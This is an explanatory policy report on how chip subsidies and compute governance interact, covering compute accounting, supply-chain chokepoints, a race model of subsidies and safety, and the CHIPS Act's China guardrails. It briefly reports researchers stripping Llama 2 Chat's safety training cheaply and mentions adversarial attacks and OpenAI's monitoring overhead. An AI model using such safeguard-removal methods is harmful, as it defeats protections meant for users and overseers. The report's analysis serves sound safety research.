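# Chip Subsidies and Compute Governance: Where Industrial Policy Helps or Hinders AI Safety

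## What chip subsidies and compute oversight are for

Chip subsidies are grants, loans, tax breaks and other support that governments offer firms to make AI chips, or build the data centres that house them, domestically. Compute governance means overseeing AI through compute, the industry's term for computing power and the chips that supply it. For example, a government may require developers to report very large training runs, block chip exports to certain countries, or try to track where exported chips end up. Several governments, above all the American one, now pursue both policies. Because both act on the same chips, a change in one can help or hinder the other.

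### AI chips and the counting of compute

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what training and running a modern AI model involves. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which descend from chips for drawing images on a screen. Google's Tensor Processing Units and Amazon's Trainium do the same arithmetic. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 when it came out in 2022, six times as much as the company's 2016 flagship, but it does seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

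Engineers count compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such steps a machine can do each second. The compute that goes into a training run is then a product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s of each chip × share of the peak reached in practice × seconds of running time

Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2×10^25 FLOP. An H100 chip peaks at 990 trillion FLOP/s, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) assumes that chips reach about 30 per cent of their peak during training. A training run of GPT-4's size would therefore need about 19 million chip-hours. Renting 25,000 H100s to finish it in a month would cost roughly $100 million.

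FLOP/s is an imprecise measure. Halving the number of digits in each calculation roughly doubles a chip's speed, so two FLOP/s figures are comparable only at the same precision. FLOP/s also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal for inference (running a finished model). Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings, estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in one year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold.

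Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. More chips account for some 40 per cent of the growth, longer runs for 33 per cent and better chips for 27 per cent. A training run that uses a fixed amount of FLOP therefore becomes ordinary quite fast. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a single site could already repeat GPT-4's training more than twenty times a month, and expected one Microsoft site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027.

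### From blueprint to data centre

Engineers at Nvidia, Google, AMD or Amazon spend a year or longer designing a chip, turning requirements into a detailed circuit layout that fits one particular factory's manufacturing process. Most of these companies own no factory, so they send the layout to a foundry, a manufacturer that builds other firms' chips to order. For AI chips, the foundry is nearly always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

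The foundry makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the process. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, then a lithography machine shines ultraviolet light onto it through a patterned mask, which works like a stencil. Developing the coating leaves the pattern as a set of gaps, and etching removes the material under them. The foundry repeats this layer by layer, over hundreds of steps. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines for it.

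An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, fast storage that sits right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it. TSMC joins the memory and processor into one unit, a step called advanced packaging. The finished units go into servers, mostly in the data centres of a few very large American cloud companies. According to Epoch AI, these companies own the majority of the world's AI compute.

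The tightest stage of the chip supply chain has shifted over time. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers took over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12 per cent of its most advanced processor wafers. Packaging and memory therefore limited the supply of AI chips that year, and a new wafer factory alone would have added few of them. Memory was still short in September 2026, when Howell's *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (2026) weighed the shortage against the risk that new investment would end in overcapacity. Policy writers call such a narrow stage a chokepoint, because the few firms or countries that hold it control what comes after.

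### The case for governing AI through compute

An early paper from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that governments focus on hardware because they cannot do much to control general-purpose software, datasets or algorithms. Sastry and colleagues expanded this argument. AI development uses data, algorithms and compute, and compute differs from the other two in four ways that matter to a regulator.

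Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and needs permits, a grid connection and a very large building. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm or leaked model can easily be copied across borders. It is quantifiable, since one can count chips and look up their speed, which nobody can do with talent. Finally, its supply chain depends on very few companies.

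Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could help a government do three things better. The first, visibility, is seeing what is going on, for instance by requiring cloud companies to report customers who rent very large amounts of compute, or by keeping an international register of AI chips. The second, allocation, is steering compute towards some projects or countries and away from others, through subsidised access for public-interest research or through export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods abroad. The third, enforcement, is getting people to follow the rules. The more speculative proposals for enforcement would build functions into the chip itself, such as a licence that a regulator renews remotely and without which the chip slows down or stops.

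Sastry and colleagues argue that regulating only what people do with finished models is not enough, because deployment is hard to monitor. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place, but a copy of it runs on a handful, and thieves or the developers themselves can spread copies widely. Regulators then no longer have the large, visible cluster of chips that made oversight practical.

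### Limits of the case, and what has changed since 2024

The same paper acknowledges that compute oversight has limits, because some dangerous systems need little compute. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, took under 10^23 FLOP to train, two orders of magnitude less than GPT-4, and a comparable model trained to design pathogens would fall below any compute threshold meant for chatbots. Changing a model after training can take even less: researchers stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Oversight also creates risks of its own. Reports on who computes what can expose personal data and trade secrets, and hackers could attack a remote off-switch or governments could be tempted to misuse it. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exempt consumer chips and small clusters. Oversight can be this narrow because AI chips for data centres made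 up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022.

Their most serious worry was efficiency, because better algorithms reach a given level of ability with less compute every year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) collects estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^24 in a little over four years at the threefold rate, or in about fourteen months at the sixtyfold rate.

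Sastry and colleagues think that whether efficiency gains undermine compute governance depends on whether one cares about models' relative or absolute ability. Efficiency gains also help the owners of large clusters, so as long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the most capable ones will come from a few developers whom a government can find. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that developers with the most compute can use their lead to build defences against weaker models, so it should be enough to govern the most capable models at any given time. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is less confident. Some abilities could be catastrophic in anyone's hands, regardless of who is ahead, and if a single consumer GPU could one day train such a system, tracking data centres would not help. He concludes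 that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well. The two sides disagree about whether defence can keep pace with attack, and both are guessing.

A second change is that some models now perform better by computing for longer when they answer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how this shift from training to use could disrupt governance, including rules that use training compute to identify powerful models. Training compute can mislead for these models, but running one for millions of users still requires very large data centres, so the compute remains visible.

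Leakage has been worse than the theory allows for. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of all Chinese compute. *International Security Applications* treats the turn to smuggling as a sign that American regulators had finally defined the right chips, because lawful workarounds had run out. This is a fair defence of how regulators defined the chips, but it does little to defend their enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) attributes the weakness to the design of the controls, which rely on someone checking who uses a chip after its sale but provide no way to do so. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that no single point of control will last and that governments need several layers.

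The physical premises have held up better. Even Barnett grants that most AI compute sits in relatively few large data centres and that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. The Chinese firm DeepSeek trained its R1 model of early 2025 on a small budget, which persuaded many observers that chip controls were futile. But DeepSeek's own leadership has said that a shortage of compute holds the company back, as BlueDot Impact's *How could governments help positively influence the trajectory of powerful AI?* points out. On balance, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one made in 2024, which is that compute still shows who is working at the frontier, but limiting it is a poor way to keep any fixed ability out of reach in the long term.

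### Industrial policy and its stated aims

Industrial policy is public support meant to build up a chosen industry. Support for AI chips and data centres takes several forms, and a single project often receives more than one.

| Form | What the state provides | Usual recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Grants and tax credits | Part of the cost of a factory | Chip and memory makers |
| Loans and shareholdings | Capital, against repayment or a stake | Chipmakers |
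| Land and permits | Sites, faster approval, help with power | Data-centre builders |
| Public computing | Machine time free or below market price | Universities, start-ups |
| Procurement | Assured demand | AI and cloud firms |
| Export promotion | Diplomatic backing and licences for sales abroad | Chip designers, cloud firms |

Governments give different audiences different reasons for chip subsidies. They cite security of supply most often. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, traces the American CHIPS Act of 2022 to the supply failures of the pandemic and to fear of depending on factories abroad. Governments also routinely promise jobs, a benefit that AI Now thinks officials often inflate. Another reason is defence, including the lead over China. President Biden called semiconductors "the ground zero of our tech competition with China". European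 governments speak more of sovereignty, since a country that rents its compute from foreign companies exposes itself to spying, price rises and political pressure.

AI Now complains that American policymakers assume more AI is good for the public and never say what the public should get from it. Whether or not that criticism is fair, the subsidies' aims seldom include protection against AI accidents and misuse.

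### Safety and national advantage

In compute governance, safety means a lower chance that AI systems cause serious harm, by accident or through misuse, whoever builds them. National advantage means that one's own country has better AI, or more of it, than its rivals. People easily confuse the two because some measures serve both, as keeping chips from a hostile army may do.

Other measures can advance AI safety or an American lead without advancing both. Requiring American developers to test their models for dangerous abilities makes the world a little safer but gives the United States no lead. Banning chip sales to China while leaving American developers free to skip such tests protects the American lead, but it improves safety only if Chinese developers are the greater danger or if American developers use the time they gain to be more careful, which the ban does not require.

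Export controls cause the most confusion because their defenders appeal to both national advantage and non-proliferation. American officials introduced them in October 2022 to slow a rival's military and technological progress. Haydn Belfield, who has written with Sastry and Heim, described the same rules as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime", a term from arms control, where the danger is the spread of the technology. A sale that keeps Chinese buyers dependent on American chips may be good policy if the purpose is advantage, but it is hard to justify as non-proliferation unless someone can check how the buyers use the chips.

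### Five effects of public support on oversight

Public support can change a government's control over AI in five ways. A single measure may work in several of these ways at once, with opposing effects, so it makes little sense to ask whether subsidies in general are good or bad for safety.

The price effect is that subsidies make compute cheaper or more plentiful. Sastry and colleagues think it likely that government backing for chip factories has already sped up AI. A grant for a packaging plant, for example, would ease one of the shortages of 2025 and let developers train larger models sooner. It would also make compute cheaper for safety researchers, so it is easier to show that the price effect exists than whether it helps or hinders safety.

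A data centre's location determines which country's law governs its chips. American inspectors with a warrant can enter a data centre in Ohio, but in Jakarta they need the Indonesian government's consent or must rely on whatever terms the seller wrote into the export agreement. A government that uses a tax break to bring a data centre into its territory gains authority over the chips inside, provided it has rules to apply.

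The concentration effect arises when support creates new producers and so weakens a chokepoint. Huawei's AI chips already come from a manufacturing chain separate from Nvidia's, and they made up about 6 per cent of the chips that the largest designers sold in 2025. According to CEPA, a think tank, Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of its top Ascend 910C chips in 2026, and Washington cannot withhold these chips. TSMC's new factories in Arizona, by contrast, change where chips are made but leave production with the same firm.

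A state can gain leverage by attaching conditions to its support. For example, a public supercomputing centre might give a university free computing time if the university agrees to test its model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. These conditions reach only those who want the support, and they are easiest to enforce while some of the money is still unpaid.

Finally, the government can have its own financial interest in chip sales. If it takes a share of the revenue from chips sold abroad, it earns money whenever it grants an export licence and forgoes money whenever it refuses one. The officials who judge whether a sale is dangerous therefore work for a government that gains revenue if they approve it.

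## A formal model of cheaper computing power and safety

When compute gets cheaper, AI developers can buy more of it for safety work, for making their systems more capable, or for both. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this choice mathematically for developers who are racing each other. The race affects the choice because compute used for safety does not help a developer win. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure on real companies, which risk losing customers to less cautious competitors if they delay a release for extra testing.

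### How the model works

Each developer buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it into an amount Xp for performance and an amount Xs for safety. Two equations turn these amounts into results:

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is the performance of the developer's system, B measures the developer's productivity, and β measures how quickly performance grows with compute. At β = 0.5, a developer must quadruple its compute to double its performance. Experiments on neural networks have found that performance grows in roughly this way. Jensen and colleagues assumed that safety follows the same pattern, with much less evidence.

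Safety, s, is the odds of causing no disaster. The probability of no disaster is s/(1+s), so if s is 9, the odds are nine to one and the probability is 90 per cent. A and α do for safety what B and β do for performance. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as it improves. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer spends more on safety. At θ = 0, performance makes no difference, and a negative θ means that better systems are easier to make safe. Researchers call the extra cost of a safe system a safety tax, and a high θ means a high tax.

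A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, so a developer with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times in three. The winner gets a prize worth 1. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and every developer bears a cost d. A developer's expected payoff is therefore:

payoff = (chance of no disaster × chance of winning) − (chance of disaster × d) − r × (Xs + Xp)

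In the basic version any developer can cause a disaster, so if two developers each have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one, the chance that both do is only 81 per cent. In an alternative version only the winner can cause a disaster. All developers choose at the same time, and Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

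### One price for everyone

Jensen and colleagues found that when developers are identical and a government changes the price of compute for all of them, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. When θ is less than α/β, a lower price makes a safe outcome more likely.

The reason is that more safety compute raises the odds of safety at a rate set by α, while more performance compute lowers them at a rate set by θβ. Multiplying both inputs by c therefore multiplies the odds by c^(α−θβ). If α = β = 0.5, scaling both inputs leaves the odds unchanged when θ = 1. If θ is 1.5, doubling both inputs multiplies the odds by 2^(−0.25), about 0.84, which lowers a 90 per cent chance of safety to 88 per cent. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling multiplies the odds by 2^0.25, about 1.19, which raises the chance from 90 to 91 per cent.

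These figures show returns to scale, not the equilibrium, in which each developer responds to a price cut by choosing how much compute to use and how to split it, given what its rivals do. When the odds of safety have worsened, each developer has more reason to put compute into safety, which offsets part of the loss. When θ is exactly α/β, the price does not affect the best split, and safety is the same at any price. The paper's abstract and algebra agree that a price rise improves safety only when θ is high, but its introduction states this condition the wrong way round.

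Critics who say that chip subsidies make AI more dangerous by speeding it up are therefore assuming a high θ. That assumption about technology may well be true, but the speed-up alone does not establish it.

### Subsidising one developer

A government can also subsidize compute for only one developer. If developers are themselves harmed by disasters, a large enough subsidy brings the probability of a disaster arbitrarily close to zero. Rivals can no longer seriously compete, so the favoured developer can use its cheap compute for safety and still be nearly certain to win.

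Smaller subsidies can reduce safety. Jensen and colleagues held one developer's price fixed and gradually lowered the other's. Unless θ was low, safety fell at first, for much the same reason that it falls after a general price cut, and recovered only once the advantage was large enough to discourage the rival. This recovery also depends on the prize staying the same size however good the winning system is. A developer that wanted more advanced AI for its own sake would keep spending on performance after its rivals had given up.

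If the government cannot afford to end the race, it has to decide whom to help. Jensen and colleagues compared two developers, one with twice the productivity B of the other, and let the subsidised one pay half price. When θ is low, both are willing to pay for safety, and helping the leader forces the laggard to cut corners to stay in contention. Helping the laggard is then often better, at least if either developer can cause a disaster. When θ is high, both are reluctant to spend on safety, and competition is most intense between close rivals. Helping the leader widens the gap and reduces some of that competition. At the highest values of θ they plotted, giving no subsidy was best, and helping the leader was better than helping the laggard or both. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case in which better systems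 are harder to make safe.

### Helping the more careful developer

Subsidising the more careful developer is not always safer. Jensen and colleagues modelled two developers who disagree about A, the productivity of safety spending. The careful one knows its true value, and the careless one overestimates it. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the careful developer is safer if the other is badly mistaken, but subsidising the careless one can be safer if their beliefs differ only a little. When every developer can cause a disaster, even a large difference in beliefs does not guarantee that subsidising the careful one is safer.

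This is because the careless developer reacts more strongly to competition. If its careful rival gets cheap compute, it cuts its safety spending to keep up, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that. If the careless developer gets the subsidy instead, it feels less pressure, and the careful one sacrifices less safety in response. In one example, the careful developer expected to lose twice as much from a disaster as its rival did, and subsidising the rival was safer at every value of θ. The argument assumes that both developers want to win, so it does not apply to an organisation that cares only about safety.

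A similar pattern appears in research on safety regulation. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a generalist developer and a specialist who must meet minimum levels of safety. In the model, weak minimums can make the technology less safe, while well-targeted ones can make it safer and leave both companies better off.

### What the model leaves out

Jensen and colleagues could not solve their equations by algebra, so they wrote a program that repeatedly computes each developer's best reply to the others until the choices stop changing. They then tested each claim at a finite set of parameter values and accepted it if it held at all of them. They describe the claims as "robust observations about the model's behavior" rather than strict mathematical results. The returns-to-scale argument gives the claim about a single price some independent support, but the advice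 about whom to subsidise rests only on the numerical checks.

They also report that they rarely found more than one equilibrium. Other race games have several. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose between safe and unsafe development. If they consider only those two fixed strategies and the maximum risk of disaster is between about 52 and 92 per cent, the game has two equilibria, one in which both play safe and one in which both play unsafe. In such cases, developers' expectations of each other may matter more than the price they pay for chips.

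Jensen and colleagues' model also does not let developers enter or leave the race, although cheap compute is likely to attract newcomers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, show why this could matter. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign at a critical number of firms. Below that number, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI. Above it, they expect to lose but race anyway, because a catastrophe would hit them even if they dropped out. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that with few rivals, extra resources may improve safety. Whether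 cheaper compute raises or lowers risk therefore depends on the number of firms in this model, and on θ in Jensen and colleagues' model. A subsidy large enough to draw in new firms could push an industry past the critical number, an effect that a model with a fixed set of developers cannot show.

In an illustrative example in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that two racing labs devote 11 per cent of their compute to making models more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With three labs, the figures rise to 50 and 75 per cent. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the change is more useful than the exact numbers. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out the opposite danger, that too few firms may enter because each would rather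 wait and learn from its rivals' experiments. If they are right, some subsidised entry might be welcome.

Jensen and colleagues' model omits time, and this omission counts more against cheap compute than any other. Its developers choose once, and how soon the race ends makes no difference. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also takes the pace of safety learning as given. Under these assumptions, if cheaper chips let developers move faster, safety research falls further behind, whatever else they buy with the savings.

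Gan's model falls between these positions. Half of the baseline safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount. If every lab's compute doubled and the shares stayed the same, capability research would run about 1.4 times as fast at a given level of capability, but safety learning would not speed up. This is close to setting α at zero, in which case a general price cut is harmful at any positive θ. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a safety rule that also ignores total compute, and acknowledges that different assumptions about safety productivity could change its numerical results. These later models do not settle the question that Jensen and colleagues left open, because they assume one answer to it.

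### Does safety work scale with compute?

Applying the result about a single price requires knowing how much the odds of safety rise when a developer doubles its safety compute, and how much they fall when it doubles its performance compute while keeping its safety compute fixed. The second quantity depends on θ, which no one has measured.

For performance, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a figure from Epoch AI's work for how capability responds to training compute, and infers that capability responds just as strongly to better algorithms. It warns that this inference may fail because algorithms may improve faster for very large models than for small ones, in which case the figure would hold only for training compute. For safety, Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models trained to be harmless improved with size at about the same rate as models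 trained to be helpful. Performance in these experiments is very different from the probability of a disaster.

Robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave, is perhaps the best-studied case. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reviews work on image recognition in which more compute for defensive training helped but did not solve the problem. A 2025 study that it cites in a later revision suggests that a language model reliably becomes more resistant when it computes for longer to produce an answer. But many attacks also succeed more often with more compute, so a general price cut helps attackers as well. Even a steep improvement in defence would therefore not show that cheap compute makes models safer.

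The clearest figure from inside a company comes from OpenAI, which introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work in August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the system adds about a fifth to the compute needed for whatever it covers. If that proportion kept the danger constant as models improved, α would equal θβ, and a general price cut would neither help nor hurt. But nobody has shown that a fixed proportion is enough. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, so it evidently needed time as well as chips.

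Safety work took about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic published the figure as part of a set of measurements that its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes for public tracking. A single week's share does not measure what the safety work achieved, but a long series from several companies would at least show whether the share falls as compute gets cheaper.

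Safety research also needs people, but the model of Jensen and colleagues leaves them out. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling compute alone raises progress by about 37 per cent. If skilled people are scarcer in safety research than in capability research, cheaper chips will help safety less.

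Some kinds of safety may need no subsidy. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that pay more for safer AI because AI mistakes cost them money, and finds that competition among those businesses generally increases investment in safety. But the paper is about lower-impact errors, which customers notice and can refuse to pay for. θ could easily be low for everyday reliability and high for catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

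### Price cuts for the industry, for one firm and for safety alone

Grants and tax credits for chip, memory and packaging factories come closest to the general price cut in the model, because they add to a supply that many buyers share. Most of those buyers are not in the race to build the most capable model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Much of the benefit therefore goes to other cloud customers. Public computing for universities is more selective, and lowers the price mainly for people outside the race.

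A loan for one company's data centre, a public site or a large government contract favours the recipient over its rivals. Private companies also give this kind of support, and Jensen and colleagues mention the discounted cloud computing that Microsoft gave OpenAI. But a subsidy large enough to end the race would be enormous. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was just under $10 billion. Paying half of that bill would cost a government almost $20 billion a year, even if Anthropic bought no more chips as a result, and Jensen and colleagues do not regard half price as an extremely large subsidy. A realistic subsidy for a leading developer is more likely to be medium-sized, which can make matters worse.

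Governments might instead pay only for safety compute. But the same chips serve both purposes, so a developer can take the help and move its own compute to performance. In a related result from Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent led the labs to raise their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, at their customers' expense. The probability of catastrophe fell from 75 to 54 per cent, but a common limit on research would have cut it to about 4 per cent. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that offer cheap compute in return for a safety commitment, which would directly address this shifting of compute.

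The opposite policy is to tax chips. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, argues that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death would justify spending $100,000 per person, at the value American policymakers place on a life. Jones ends by asking whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, the higher price would itself improve safety only if θ were high. But the revenue could pay for safety research whatever the value of θ, and it could go to researchers who are not in the race.

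## The CHIPS Act: grants, conditions and government shareholdings

The CHIPS Act of 2022 pays companies to make chips in the United States if they accept limits on what they do in China. Ebrahimi (2023) wrote in *CHIPS China Guardrails* that no other chip-producing country had attached national-security conditions of this kind to its subsidies. The Act is therefore the best available evidence of which conditions chipmakers will accept and how well those conditions hold once a new government takes office.

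### Grants, research money and a tax credit

Congress gave the Department of Commerce $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research. The factory money goes to plants that make or package chips, or that make the materials and machines chipmakers need. Most of it is paid as grants, though Commerce may use up to $6 billion of it to back as much as $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees. Congress later reserved $3.5 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to provide advanced chips for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

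A 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines public spending for Congress, found that the Commerce Department had awarded about $31.7 billion in grants to 24 companies for 49 projects by mid-July (*Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements*, 2026).

The tax credit is a separate subsidy, which the Treasury oversees. Congress set it at 25 per cent of a company's qualifying investment in a chip factory and raised it to 35 per cent in 2025. Companies can claim it only for factories they begin building by the end of 2026.

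For a large project, the tax credit can be worth more than the grant. Samsung's grant of about $4.7 billion covers nearly 13 per cent of the $37 billion it expected to invest in Texas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). At the 35 per cent rate, the credit would exceed that grant even if only half of the investment qualified. Yet the credit carries fewer conditions. Companies claiming it face limits on expansion abroad similar to those for grants, according to *CHIPS Act* (2022), a guide by the law firm Orrick. But officials do not negotiate a contract with each claimant, so they cannot add requirements beyond those in tax law.

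### How Commerce chose the recipients

The U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* section requires a grant applicant to have an offer of support from a state or local government, a commitment to train workers, and a plan to keep the factory running without further federal grants. The Commerce Department signed preliminary agreements with the applicants it thought most likely to succeed, examined their finances and plans, and then negotiated final contracts.

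Commerce announced its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the Act passed. By the end of January 2025 it had completed awards for 40 projects. About 59 per cent of the money was for the most advanced logic chips, the class that includes AI processors, and about 20 per cent was for the most advanced memory. Another 12 companies had preliminary agreements, but as of June 2026 there was no public sign that any had received a final award.

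Some companies timed their factories around the grants. In January 2024, TSMC announced that its second Arizona factory would start production at least a year late, and gave uncertainty about its grant as one reason. Companies willing to delay a factory over a grant had a strong motive to accept the Commerce Department's terms.

### The limit on expansion in China

By the day of the award, every recipient signs an agreement with Commerce that bars it and its corporate group, for the next ten years, from any significant transaction that materially expands chip manufacturing in a "foreign country of concern". These are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Officials call this condition and a second one on joint research the "guardrails".

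Congress left it to Commerce to decide how much a recipient may expand. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency in charge of the grants, set the limit in a September 2023 rule, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding*. A recipient may not raise an existing factory's capacity by more than 5 per cent by adding production lines, clean rooms (the dust-free halls where chips are made) or other space. Capacity means the number of wafers a factory can start in a year or, for a packaging plant, the number of packages it can finish. If a Chinese factory could start a million wafers a year when its owner signed the agreement, the owner may add space for at most another 50,000 over the whole ten years.

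Older types of chip, known as legacy chips, get looser treatment. For logic chips the dividing line is the 28-nanometre generation, and the rule sets comparable lines for memory and packaging. A recipient may expand an existing legacy factory in China by up to 10 per cent. It may also build a new one there if at least 85 per cent of the output, by value, ends up in finished products used in China. A chip in a washing machine sold in Shanghai counts towards that share, but not if the machine goes to Germany. Ebrahimi points out that this exception keeps China dependent on American companies' chips, and asks whether Chinese authorities will obstruct the checks that companies need to make on where their chips go.

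The exception does not cover the chips that matter most for AI. It excludes the transistor designs that modern processors use and the three-dimensional packaging that stacks chips on top of each other. It also excludes some older chips with military value, such as radiation-resistant ones. Commerce drew up that list with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to the Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final National Security Guardrails for CHIPS for America*.

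The September rule mistakenly defined a material expansion as growth at an existing factory, so a recipient could seemingly build a new advanced factory in China without breaking its agreement. On 28 December 2023 NIST added "any construction of a new facility for semiconductor manufacturing" to the definition. In the amending notice, the Federal Register's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), NIST said that it had always meant to cover new factories and that companies commenting on the draft had understood it that way. The exception for new legacy factories remains in place.

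Two gaps remain. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the limit does not apply to factories for chipmaking machines or materials. A recipient may also install better equipment in an existing Chinese factory, so long as total capacity does not rise and export controls allow the equipment. A factory that moves to a denser manufacturing process gets more computing power out of the same number of wafers, so the guardrail limits the size of recipients' Chinese factories, but only export controls limit the compute they produce.

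### Joint research and licensing

The second guardrail bars a recipient from knowingly doing joint research, or sharing technology under licence, with a "foreign entity of concern" on anything that raises national-security concerns. Such entities include organisations on American sanctions and export blacklists, companies based in the four countries, and companies elsewhere in which those countries' governments hold at least a quarter of the shares, votes or board seats. A Chinese citizen counts as one while in China, but not while working lawfully in the United States or South Korea. The restricted subjects include the chips on the national-security list and many chip technologies that already need an export licence.

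NIST received 27 sets of comments on its draft and accepted many of the industry's requests. Recipients may still license patents, which are already public, work with Chinese companies in international standards bodies, and service equipment they have sold. They may also share the technical details a contractor needs to package their chips, because packaging firms in China are hard to replace and handle chips that someone else has already made. They may continue research that was already under way if they list it in their agreement.

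NIST refused requests that would have weakened the guardrail. Semiconductor equipment makers and their suppliers wanted to keep testing materials with listed Chinese entities, but NIST thought this could help China make advanced chips for its military. Ebrahimi reports that TSMC and the Korean industry association asked Commerce to make the guardrail cover only companies already on export blacklists. Commerce replied that grant conditions should go further than export controls because the Act's purpose is broader than stopping dangerous exports. A recipient may therefore have to turn down a partnership even if it could get an export licence for it.

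### Notice, review and clawback

A recipient that plans to expand in China must tell Commerce beforehand, even if it believes an exception applies. The notice, certified by its chief executive, describes the deal, the factory's capacity and the chips it will make. Commerce has 90 days to make an initial decision, or longer if it needs more information. If Commerce refuses, the company has 14 days to ask for reconsideration. After a final refusal, it has 45 days to certify that it has abandoned the deal.

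If the company expands anyway, Commerce takes back the entire grant, which is called a clawback. Breaking the condition on joint research carries the same penalty. For expansion, Commerce may instead negotiate a "mitigation agreement", in which the company takes steps to reduce the security risk, and then waive some or all of the repayment.

NIST assumed it would receive at most ten notices a year and estimated that reviewing them would cost about $110,000. It also saw little need for inspections, because a chip factory takes years to build, needs expensive machines and attracts trade press coverage. Sastry and colleagues make a similar argument about large data centres.

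That reasoning does not apply to joint research, which needs no new building. One commenter warned NIST that China could easily set up small research bodies that only look independent, and that the government would have to keep updating its lists to catch them. NIST replied that it expects recipients to investigate their partners properly. The research condition therefore relies much more on companies to police themselves.

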